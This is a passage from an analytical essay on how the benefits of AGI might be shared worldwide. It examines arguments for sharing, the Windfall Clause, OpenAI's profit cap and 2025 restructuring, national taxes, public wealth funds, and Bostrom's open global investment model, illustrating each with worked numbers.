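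Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to let everyone benefit. This is a sensible way to distribute benefits, but it doesn't show that a newborn child or an isolated islander contributed anything. To include such people, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the idea that natural resources belong to humanity in common, which the pamphleteer Thomas Paine defended in the 1790s. That is a different argument, and people who think countries own their own minerals will reject it.

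### The common good principle

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only "for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with widely shared moral ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on the book, he thought it wise to promote such a principle early, before anyone knew who would gain most from ignoring it.

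Diminishing returns to income are one reason for countries to agree to share the benefits of AGI before anyone knows which country will build it. Imagine ten countries, each with an income of 100 and an equal chance of being the one that builds AGI and sees its income rise to 10,000. With logarithmic utility, each country would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed income of about 158. If they agree to split the gain equally, each receives 1,090, so all ten should agree.

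An agreement is harder to reach once one country becomes the favourite. A country with an 80% chance of winning values the gamble at about 3,980, so it would refuse an equal split and need about 39% of the gain. The other nine could still divide the remainder and get almost 770 each, compared with roughly 111 for their small chances of winning. An agreement therefore remains possible in principle, as long as the winner honours it. One reader in the discussion doubts that it would, arguing that everyone would support the principle beforehand but a party that gained an advantage would be unlikely to share with its competitors.

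Bostrom and his co-authors add that AGI might make generosity very cheap. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. With today's population, output would have to grow about 56-fold, which would take about 136 years at 3% annual growth or 15 years at 30%. At today's output, 5% would pay each person about $720 a year, still a large rise for someone who lives on $3 a day.

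In such a rich world, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% could matter more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%. The paper calls the minimum it proposes "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It also applies the idea to other aims, such as better treatment of animals, that would take only a small fraction of the world's resources and that hardly anyone opposes except because of the cost. For example, a ruler who cared even slightly about animals could afford to close every factory farm.

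Growth can't satisfy every desire, however. Even if everyone became ten times richer, only a tenth of people could be in the richest tenth, and only one country could have the strongest army. A government that cares mainly about its rank may prefer a world where it has an income of 200 and its rival has 100 to one where both have 1,000. The ten-country bargain would fail for such governments, because it assumes that each government cares only about its own income.

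Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people's appetite for power also has limits, and that most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is probably true of most people, but those who compete to lead governments and AI companies may well be exceptions. Money could become harder to share too. *Superintelligence 28* notes that the value of extra money may fall less quickly in future if it can buy more years of life as well as entertainment.

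### Prudence

A country that gets nothing from AGI has little reason to protect it. It might shelter criminals who steal models, refuse to share information about attacks, or sabotage data centres. In the countries that develop AGI, people who have lost their jobs might riot or vote to ban it. If sharing prevents enough of this trouble to outweigh what the government gives up, even a selfish government should share.

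*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a Substack essay, makes this case for the United States. It suggests, for instance, that Washington could give its allies monitored access to private frontier models in exchange for their stopping the spread of weaponised AI inside their borders. Its precedent is the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. On a smaller scale, Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-position data with other governments, including that of China, a rival, because a collision in orbit would endanger everyone's satellites.

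Suppose a government expects a 10% chance each year of sabotage that would cost it $1 trillion. If sharing $50 billion a year cuts the chance to 4%, the government saves an average of $60 billion a year, which is more than it shares. But if AI guards and surveillance have already cut the chance to 3%, sharing can save at most $30 billion a year, so a selfish government will stop sharing.

The prudential argument weakens as the leader gains power. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that automated security could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. Such a regime would have little to fear from the people it excluded.

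Even while the argument works, it favours those with something to offer or withhold. Dennis and colleagues observe that American controls on chip exports need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those places can ask for a good deal in return. Malawi has no comparable leverage. When a powerful state does court poorer ones, it may want their votes at the United Nations or want them to buy from its companies. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its fundamental principles, and in 2024 the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million to widen access to AI in developing countries. That is about 14 cents for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. The partnership was never meant as a cash transfer, but a sum that small is better suited to diplomacy than to redistribution.

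A vaccine shared for a bad motive works just as well, but the motive affects how long the supply lasts, because a government that shares in order to beat a rival may lose interest once the rival gives up. Sharing intended to slow the race has the same weakness, and it would also require directing very large sums to the competitors.

### Objections to any duty to share

Many people think a government should look after its own citizens first. A voter in Ohio who has lost her job to AI may reasonably ask why the proceeds should go to Bangladesh. Rich countries already put their own citizens first. The United Nations asks them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 did so in 2023.

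This objection is strong against charity but much weaker against compensation. A father may feed his own children before strangers, but that doesn't entitle him to dump his rubbish in a stranger's garden to save his family money. If American companies endanger Bangladeshis, what they owe doesn't depend on whether every American is comfortable.

Libertarians object that inventors and investors own what they create, and that taking it by force is wrong even for a good cause. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that owning yourself doesn't by itself make you the owner of anything else. A property right imposes a duty on everyone else to keep away, and anyone claiming such a right has to explain how one person's invention creates that duty for billions of others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that inventors may deserve more than other people, and reject only a claim to exclusive benefit. Self-ownership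 also gives libertarians a reason to hesitate, because it entitles people to object when a company puts their lives at risk without asking.

A more practical objection is that if competition soon makes AI cheap everywhere, a sharing programme may be an expensive way to do what would happen anyway. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. They noted that prices were falling rapidly. A 99% fall would bring the cost to 18 cents a month, less than 0.2% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia.

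Cheap models still require electricity and a connection. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's present course could leave billions of people without meaningful access. Markets also spread the service without spreading the profits. A clerk in Nairobi who loses her job to an AI system can use a similar system at home for a few cents, but that doesn't replace her wages. The market objection is therefore persuasive against subsidising chatbots for people who can already afford them, but much less so against payments to people who have lost their wages.

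### Dependence

Some critics of benefit sharing want poorer countries to have more than its supporters offer. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that the word "sharing" can disguise dependence, and that "benefits" can hide how much of the profit came from extraction. They expect current efforts to strengthen the United States and China, because those countries control the technology and will set the terms.

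Dennis and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing help could leave a country more vulnerable than it was before receiving it. Suppose hospitals in Ghana come to rely on a free American system for reading scans, and patients benefit. Ten years later, the US government threatens to withdraw the system unless Ghana stops buying Chinese telephone equipment. By then Ghana has trained fewer radiologists and has no easy replacement, so the gift has made the country easier to coerce.

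Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that benefit sharing has a poor record in other fields. International health agreements promise countries that supply genetic resources a share of what researchers make from them, such as products for fighting pandemics, but the supplying countries usually don't get these products. The United Nations has called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most poorer countries have gained little from space technology. Countries that dislike the terms they are offered may have fewer alternatives with AI than with foreign aid, because middle powers give plenty of aid but supply much less AI.

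These examples show that promises of sharing often fail, not that successful sharing does harm. A country can also become dependent on a foreign service it buys at full price. Refusing help would also hurt patients in Ghana. The critique is most convincing about the terms of an offer. A long contract, a right to keep using the system and money to train local staff would leave Ghana much freer than a service that a foreign official can switch off.

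Wiaterek and Snoeij want recipients to bargain together, perhaps with India as their champion. When they wrote in April 2025, India was OpenAI's second-largest market, so it could demand access to frontier models and the means to build its own. It is uncertain whether India would use this influence for Malawi or only for itself.

### A claim instead of a gift

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer an alternative to both charity and bargaining. Their "Central Claim" is that advanced technology belongs to the world, in the sense that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from it. The mere opportunity to benefit is not enough, so a free medical app would not satisfy the claim of a village without electricity, where nobody could use it.

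The claim rests on five arguments, including versions of the ones from diminishing returns and common contribution. Another appeals to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits" but also protects authors' material interests. This argument is strong where people lack food or medicine, but it no longer applies once they have the essentials.

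The other two arguments have no such limit. The first concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference. If undeserved disadvantages are unfair, people who control a powerful way to reduce them have a reason to use it. The second concerns the world economy, whose rules on trade and resources shape the lives of people who never agreed to them. If these rules are unjust, those who profit from them should help repair the damage.

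In at least some versions of the argument, states are responsible first, and others become responsible when states fail. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh therefore assign duties to the people who build, fund and manage technology. This may require companies to do too much of what governments ought to do. It could also give companies more power, since a firm that took over a failing state's health service would make decisions that voters could not reverse.

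The paper leaves the method open. It allows for free services, open models, low prices, payments from profits and new international institutions, and judges each by whether people actually benefit. This flexibility makes the claim easier to accept but harder to enforce. "Something significant" for everyone could mean $6 a year or $6,000. A reader who rejects one of the arguments may accept another, but even together they don't establish an amount.

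### Money, power or neither

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the right to benefit from the technology and the right to help govern it as separate. They think the second is probably justified too, but they don't try to establish it. The case for giving people a say rests on different premises from the case for giving them money.

| Argument | Support for money | Support for a say in decisions | Strongest claim |
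|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for risk | Yes, for harms that money can offset | Yes, over which risks to run | Everyone exposed |
| Diminishing returns | Yes | Little, beyond control of one's own life | The poorest |
| Common contribution | Yes, but without a definite amount | Weak | Those who contributed most |
| Common good principle | Yes, especially after great growth | Left open | Everyone |
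| Prudence | Only if it buys cooperation | Only if it buys cooperation | Those who can help or do harm |
| Dependence | Not by itself | Yes | Countries that rely on foreign AI |

Libertarian and market arguments support neither a share of the money nor a say in decisions, although a libertarian may still accept compensation for danger. Prudence also gives the leader no reason to offer either to a country too weak to help or harm it. If the danger is extinction, giving everyone more money does not address it. A say in decisions would help only if people used it to reduce the danger, and voters eager for the profits might not.

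Money is practical because people can spend it on whatever they need most. But it may not address a country's wish to decide its own future or take part in developing AI, according to GovAI's summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. A fund that paid every person $720 a year would greatly help the poorest, but it would not give them a way to object to new training runs.

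## Sharing the money through pledges, taxes and public funds

Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, it was worried about criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money to spend on welfare in the colony. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

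*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cites this case as a precedent for sharing an unexpected fortune. It proposes that AI companies promise a share of any such fortune before they earn it. A company with a small chance of earning trillions gives up little by making the promise, but once it has the money, its shareholders will want to keep it.

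### From signature to payout

A company that adopts the Windfall Clause signs a contract with a distributor, an organisation that will receive the money and spend it for the benefit of humanity. Each year the company compares its profits before income tax with world output, as measured by a body such as the World Bank. It owes nothing until its profits exceed 0.1% of world output, then pays a rising percentage of each additional slice of profit, as people do with income tax. O'Keefe and his co-authors offer these rates only as an illustration.

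| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company pays |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in profit. It pays nothing on the first $120 billion. On the next $1,080 billion it pays 1%, or $10.8 billion, and on the remaining $800 billion it pays 20%, or $160 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, which is 8.5% of its profits and about $21 for each person alive. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of profit.

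| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% | $0.46 |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | 8.5% | $21 |
| $5 trillion | $770.8 billion | 15.4% | $94 |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% | $750 |

These thresholds are very high. When the report appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits had passed the first one, and Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output. Anthropic's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, well below the $120 billion in profit at which payments would begin. The 1% band is partly meant to test the system with small early payments, which would also make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

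The payment also depends on how many companies share the profits. One signatory earning $2 trillion would owe $170.8 billion, but two earning $1 trillion each would owe $8.8 billion each, or $17.6 billion in total. Ten companies earning $200 billion each would owe $8 billion between them, or about $1 per person. The clause is therefore designed for a world in which one company wins. If several developers reach AGI and divide the market, their combined profits could be large while each owes little.

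### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues outline three bodies that could distribute the money. One is a fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would look for the projects that do the most good. To limit favouritism, managers could veto one another's suspicious grants and couldn't approve any that mainly helped their own country. Another is a "Windfall Trust", in which everyone alive would be an equal beneficiary. The last is a group of specialised teams that would apply AI to goals governments have already agreed on, such as the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty and disease.

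Dividing $170.8 billion equally among everyone in the world would give a Malawian farmer $21, about a week's income for someone who lives on $3 a day. If the money went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $244. O'Keefe and his co-authors also cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, more cost-effective than cash. But a fund that sent nothing to rich countries might lose their support, and it would probably need their courts to enforce the contract.

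Few charities face much legal scrutiny, since usually only a state attorney general can sue their managers for misusing money. The report therefore suggests that the fund's charter give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

### Why a company might sign, and when

Signing a pledge might please a company's customers and attract researchers who want a responsible employer. It might also discourage governments from seizing the company, particularly foreign governments whose citizens expect a share of the money. The company starts to benefit when it signs but wouldn't have to pay until much later, if ever.

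The law also limits what directors can give away. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable and they believe it serves the company. Courts use the limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide. The payment pledged by a company earning $5 trillion would exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that courts should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day the company made it.

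The paper gives the example of a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future costs at 10% a year, it puts the present cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. This calculation multiplies the cost by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing it by 1.1, the more usual method, gives $1.08 billion, which a large company could still afford.

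The expected cost is much higher if the fortune seems close. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of owing $170.8 billion a year forever, starting in five years. The expected cost today is then about $117 billion, which its directors would find much harder to describe as a reasonable donation. The paper called the project time-sensitive because a company with a clear prospect of enormous profits would be less likely to sign. For developers who tell investors that AGI is a few years away, signing may already no longer be cheap.

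### Ways to escape the promise

The clause bases the payment on profit, which a company can deliberately reduce. If the company earning $2 trillion spent another $800 billion on researchers and rented computing power, its profit would fall to $1.2 trillion and its payment from $170.8 billion to $10.8 billion. Its shareholders might not mind, since the spending could make their shares more valuable. One remedy is to base the payment on the company's market value, which managers can't easily hold down without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe a large sum in a year when it made a loss.

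Moving profits to a subsidiary is easier to prevent, because the contract can count the whole group's profits wherever it earns them. Selling the technology is harder to deal with. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would gain nothing by accepting less than the technology was worth. Their argument works if everyone already knows the technology's value. Suppose instead that a laboratory's research has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 trillion. A buyer that has not signed the clause might pay $1 trillion for it today. Even if the entire price counted as profit, the laboratory would owe only $8.8 billion, and the buyer would owe nothing if the research succeeded.

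A signatory would also have to compete with companies that made no promise. At $5 trillion of profit, a non-signatory could offer investors all of its pre-tax earnings, while the signatory could offer about 85%. The report tentatively suggests paying the distributor in shares and letting the company sell new investors preferred shares, which would protect them by ensuring they are paid from profits before the distributor. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably helps less generous companies win. The clause also wouldn't do much to reduce the pressure to race, since 8.5% is well below the 40% that the loser would need in Tan's example.

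The most basic problem is enforcement. A company that owed $170.8 billion would be one of the most powerful organisations on Earth. It could hire the best lawyers, use its own AI to find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. The report suggests making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would make a trial fairer, but a court also needs a government willing to enforce its orders. If the US government wanted to keep the money in the country, the distributor might collect nothing even with a perfect legal case.

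A contract can also change if both sides agree. The company might offer the distributor a smaller, more certain sum instead of the original share, and a cautious board could accept. OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it made roughly this kind of exchange in 2025.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Four years later it created a company that could raise money from investors but limited what they could earn. OpenAI (2019) said that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. Later investors would negotiate their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower.

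The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes, and those who did couldn't vote on payouts to investors. But the same announcement included the warning that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI changed its profit cap more than once. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”* reports that in 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Press reports in 2023 claimed that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would double in about four years and pass 600 times within ten. Profits would have to grow faster than the cap before the nonprofit received any.

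By 2025 the arrangement was also making it harder to raise money. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose. By September the company was promising, in its chairman's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), that the nonprofit would keep control and also receive shares worth more than $100 billion.

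OpenAI completed the change, which removed the cap, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion and a right to more if the company reaches a certain valuation, according to Taylor (2025) in *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from AI risks. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation's shares as conventional equity, with all stockholders gaining proportionally when the company's value rises.

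### What the nonprofit gave up

Not For Private Gain's *November update*, published by critics of the restructuring, puts the Foundation's stake at 26% of the company and notes that the Foundation no longer has a claim to profits above the cap. Whether this was a good deal depends on how valuable the company becomes.

Let V be all the money that OpenAI eventually generates for its owners and C the total that the capped investors and employees could have received. Under the old system the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was below C. Under the new one it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when

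V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74 ≈ 1.35C.

OpenAI has not published C. The table assumes that C was $1 trillion, that the caps never rose, and that the Foundation keeps exactly 26%.

| Total value for owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
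| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes very successful by ordinary standards, but much worse if it earns the enormous profits it designed the cap for. In the last row, investors and employees gain $13.8 trillion from the change. The right to additional shares would reduce the difference, but Not For Private Gain says the value of that right is unspecified. New share issues could increase the difference by diluting the Foundation's holding.

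The exchange is defensible, because under the cap the nonprofit might have waited decades for money that never came. It now has a valuable asset and benefits when the company reinvests its profits. But the trade removed most of the public's share in the outcome people worried about, and it happened years before OpenAI had trillions of dollars to protect.

### The attorneys general

Two elected officials could have tried to block the change. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". In the negotiations she therefore represented people worldwide, most of whom could not vote for her and had probably never heard of her.

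Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, secured concessions. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. But neither official restored the cap. Jennings hired a financial adviser to help judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. Bonta's agreement (California Department of Justice, 2025) relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

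Much of the Californian agreement concerns California itself. It includes praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and OpenAI commits to keeping its headquarters there, subject to its directors' legal duties. This focus is unsurprising, since Bonta has to protect charitable assets in California, but it shows how a promise to humanity can become partly about local interests when a state government enforces it.

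The agreement can end only if both sides consent, but the nonprofit's board may still give up its controlling shares. The board must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. The state can use that time to object or go to court, but the agreement doesn't give it an automatic veto. Experts and campaigners interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) feared that OpenAI was misusing the tax exemptions that charities receive. The article describes the nonprofit as only "nominally" in control.

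### Taxes

A tax applies to generous and selfish competitors alike, whether or not they agree to it, and a government can force them to pay. Elected politicians decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept these advantages and don't intend the clause to replace taxation. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, would allow the contract to release a company if its taxes and pledge together became too heavy. *Democratising AI* (2023), which surveys ways to spread AI's profits, treats the clause as a middle ground and reports doubts that taxes alone could deal with a monopolist's windfall.

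One reason for doubt is that multinationals can move profits on paper. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025) found that oil, gas and mining companies allocate a third of their profits to countries where they extract nothing. If an AI company did the same with $2 trillion of profit, a government that taxed it at 20% would collect $267 billion instead of $400 billion. The problem could easily be worse for AI, because a company can't move an oil field but can assign the rights to a model to a subsidiary almost anywhere.

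Rules against this already exist, including a global minimum tax meant to ensure that large multinationals pay at least 15% wherever they book their profits. In a policy brief based on the same research, Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) warn that the minimum tax may not be enough to protect revenue from oil and minerals. They recommend enforcing the rules more strictly when prices are rising and building strong safeguards against avoidance into any special windfall tax.

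A government can avoid some of these difficulties by taxing AI use instead of profits, as the position paper on the Compute North and South proposes. But the revenue depends on how much AI the country buys. If Kenyan businesses spent $1 billion a year on it, a 10% tax would raise $100 million, less than $2 per Kenyan. The businesses and their customers would also bear some of the tax.

Taxes on the developers themselves would raise far more, but mainly for the countries where they are based. If the United States collected 20% of a $2 trillion annual profit and divided it among its own people, each would receive about $1,160. If it divided the money among everyone alive, each would receive $49. A politician who proposed the second plan would be asking every American voter to give up more than $1,100 a year for people who can't vote in American elections. National schemes leave foreigners out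 mostly for this reason, and designing the taxes better won't change that.

### Public wealth funds

A government can also save a windfall instead of spending it. A public wealth fund invests income from a source such as oil and uses the returns to support public services or pay dividends. By 2020, these funds held well over $8 trillion, according to O'Keefe and his co-authors, and Norway's held more than $1 trillion. That fund is meant to let present and future generations benefit from the country's oil.

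A fund of a given size can pay each person more when the population is small. If Norway's trillion-dollar fund earned 4% a year after inflation, the returns would come to about $7,400 a year for each of the country's roughly 5.4 million people. To give everyone on Earth $720 a year at the same rate of return, a fund would need about $148 trillion, which is more than a year of world output. A fund for humanity would therefore have to own a large part of the world's capital or begin by paying very little.

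A public fund would need a way to acquire its assets. One design, the Sovereign Automation Fund, would collect shares in AI companies and give its members dividends and a vote. The members could be the citizens of one country or everyone alive. Since the fund would own shares from the start, companies would get used to it before profits became enormous. However, buying large stakes would be extremely expensive, and a government that took them without paying would face lawsuits and accusations of theft. Money from taxes or a windfall pledge could gradually build up such a fund, but taxpayers in the country that supplied the money would probably expect to be the members.

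The Windfall Clause, the tax on AI use and the Sovereign Automation Fund are still proposals. OpenAI's new structure, however, has taken effect. It came from negotiations with two attorneys general rather than from legislation.

### Which promises would hold

A scheme for sharing AGI profits with the world should bind the payer before the profits arrive, reach people in other countries, and be hard for the payer to undo. Pledges, taxes and public funds differ in how well they meet each of these requirements.

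| Device | Binds before the money arrives? | Crosses borders? | Can the payer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Yes, if companies sign early | Yes, by design | Not alone, but it can reduce its profits, sell early or pressure the distributor |
| OpenAI's cap of 2019 | Yes | Yes, through the nonprofit's mission | OpenAI and its nonprofit replaced it in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Yes, it already owns them | Yes, if its board chooses | The company can't simply take them back, but it can dilute them |
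| National tax on developers | Only if a law already exists | Rarely | A company can shift profits or lobby, and a new government can repeal the tax |
| National wealth fund | Only if it already has assets or a legal claim to future income | Usually not | The companies can't take the assets back, but the government can spend them |

Taxes are the most effective of these devices against a company that doesn't want to pay, provided its own government wants to collect. They are the least effective at reaching the people who most need the money. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, could send money to a village in Malawi without the approval of the American Congress, but nobody in that village could force the company to pay.

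An international tax might combine the advantages of both. But the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, would have to agree to collect money for other countries, and it would have little reason to do so unless they offered something in return. More modestly, a company could transfer shares to an independent fund before it became dominant. The fund's directors should have no ties to the company and should need approval from representatives of several countries before exchanging the shares. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were only partly independent of the company, and they needed no such approval when the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap.

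## Sharing ownership and votes in the project that builds AGI

A pledge to share AGI's profits works only if the company keeps its word after becoming enormously rich. Shareholders are in a stronger position, because they own part of the company before the profits arrive, and some can vote on what it does. If people all over the world owned shares in the organisation that built AGI, they would depend less on its later generosity.

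Two proposals describe in detail how ownership of AGI development could be shared. Bostrom would let anyone buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Forethought would have a group of governments jointly own a single project, as governments once jointly owned a network of communications satellites.

### Shares for anyone who can pay

In Bostrom's open global investment model, private companies build AGI, and individuals, pension funds and governments anywhere can buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, sets safety rules and promises not to nationalise the companies, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. The companies accept stricter internal oversight than most large firms have, such as a board that meets more often.

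In Bostrom's fullest example, the host government helps a single company, AGI Corp, get far ahead. The government could subsidise AGI Corp, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy them up without objections from competition authorities. It could even require a licence to develop AGI and issue only one. People and governments in rival countries could still buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom also describes a version in which several companies compete without this help. An investor who didn't know which would win could buy shares in all of them.

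The main argument for a single company is safety. If AGI Corp had no competitor close behind, it could stop for several months to test a worrying model, whereas a company that paused with a rival a few weeks behind might lose its lead to someone less careful. Competition makes more sense if AGI turns out to be much like earlier technologies, since competition usually brings faster progress and lower prices.

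Owning part of AGI Corp might not bring much control. Bostrom suggests that it could issue Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with 10 and Class C shares with 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, but the company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and give Class C to founders. If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Chinese investors who bought 20% of the company in Class A shares would own a fifth of the profits but have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrative, and he would like both profits and votes to reach many people. Founders could use such shares to keep control, however, and Anthropic's founders kept a majority in most votes when their company went public.

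### Why Bostrom prefers it if AGI is near

Much of this system already exists. When Bostrom wrote in 2025, Alphabet and Meta were public companies, and large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in private AI companies. A government could move closer to his model just by encouraging foreign investors and promising to respect their property, whereas an organisation that needed five years of treaty negotiations would come too late if AGI arrived in three.

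The model also needs no government money, because private investors and existing pension funds can pay. The people who run and finance AI companies would probably prefer new shareholders to nationalisation or to a state project that put them out of business. Bostrom compares his model with alternatives that might actually happen. He doesn't claim that it is the best imaginable, and would welcome a more cooperative arrangement if one became possible.

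He admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI began to improve very quickly, just as it would be for running a military campaign. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a formal partnership. Each of these steps would leave more to a few people's judgement, and shareholders would need more protection against the government.

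### Who could buy in

In September 2026, Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that price, 1% of the company would cost $14 billion. Norway could pay for it with about 0.7% of its public wealth fund, now worth roughly $2 trillion. A country with an annual output of $100 billion would have to spend 14% of it, roughly the share that the government of a typical poor country collects in tax.

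Suppose OpenAI later earned $2 trillion a year, paid a fifth of it in tax and distributed the rest. Ignoring any new shares issued in the meantime, an engineer in Toronto who had invested $50,000 would receive about $57,000 a year. A Malawian farmer who had managed to save and invest $50 would receive about $57 a year. Both would earn the same rate of return, but the engineer would gain a thousand times as much. The farmer also couldn't afford to lose her $50 if the company failed.

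Waiting until success was certain would not help poor buyers either. If investors valued the company at 20 times its profits after tax, it would be worth $32 trillion, and a 1% stake would cost $320 billion. The new owner would earn an ordinary 5% a year, and most of the windfall would already have gone to earlier shareholders.

Bostrom replies that the poor would have even less under the realistic alternatives. He estimates that the world's stock ownership has a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of about 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient for global ownership of AGI would be 0.96, because 95.8% of humanity would own nothing. Governments and charities could also buy shares for people who can't afford them, and shareholders' countries could tax their gains.

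This is a fair argument against an American monopoly, but it does little to show that the model is equal. At 0.92, most people would still own almost nothing. The calculation also covers only ownership, and people might benefit in other ways. An American project that gave a tenth of its profits to the world could do more for the farmer than a stock market would.

### Shareholders and safety

Critics on LessWrong, where Bostrom also published the paper, objected that shareholders would want profits. One argued that humanity's fate would depend on a board with legal and financial reasons to serve a much smaller group. Bostrom replied that governments could regulate AGI companies, probably more strictly than other firms. A dangerous project at a company would need approval from both the company and its host government, whereas a government project would need only the government's. AGI Corp could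 also become a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to put a public mission before profit. Shareholders might also vote against a profitable product that endangered them and their families.

The double check protects people only if the company and the government disagree. Both might want to deploy a risky system because they fear China.

Shares could also make their owners more willing to take risks. In the earlier example, a bystander who stood to gain 0.2 from AGI and lose 10 in a disaster should accept a risk of up to 2%. If shares raised her possible gain to 2, she should accept up to 17%, so she would have less reason to vote for caution.

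Bostrom hopes foreign shareholders would be less eager to race, since they would gain if an American project succeeded. He accepts that this would not make rivals abandon their own projects today, though they might work less urgently. In Tan's running example, each side would have to own 40% of whatever the other built, twice the limit Bostrom suggests for any one country. Even that might not be enough, because shares don't protect a government from a rival's army.

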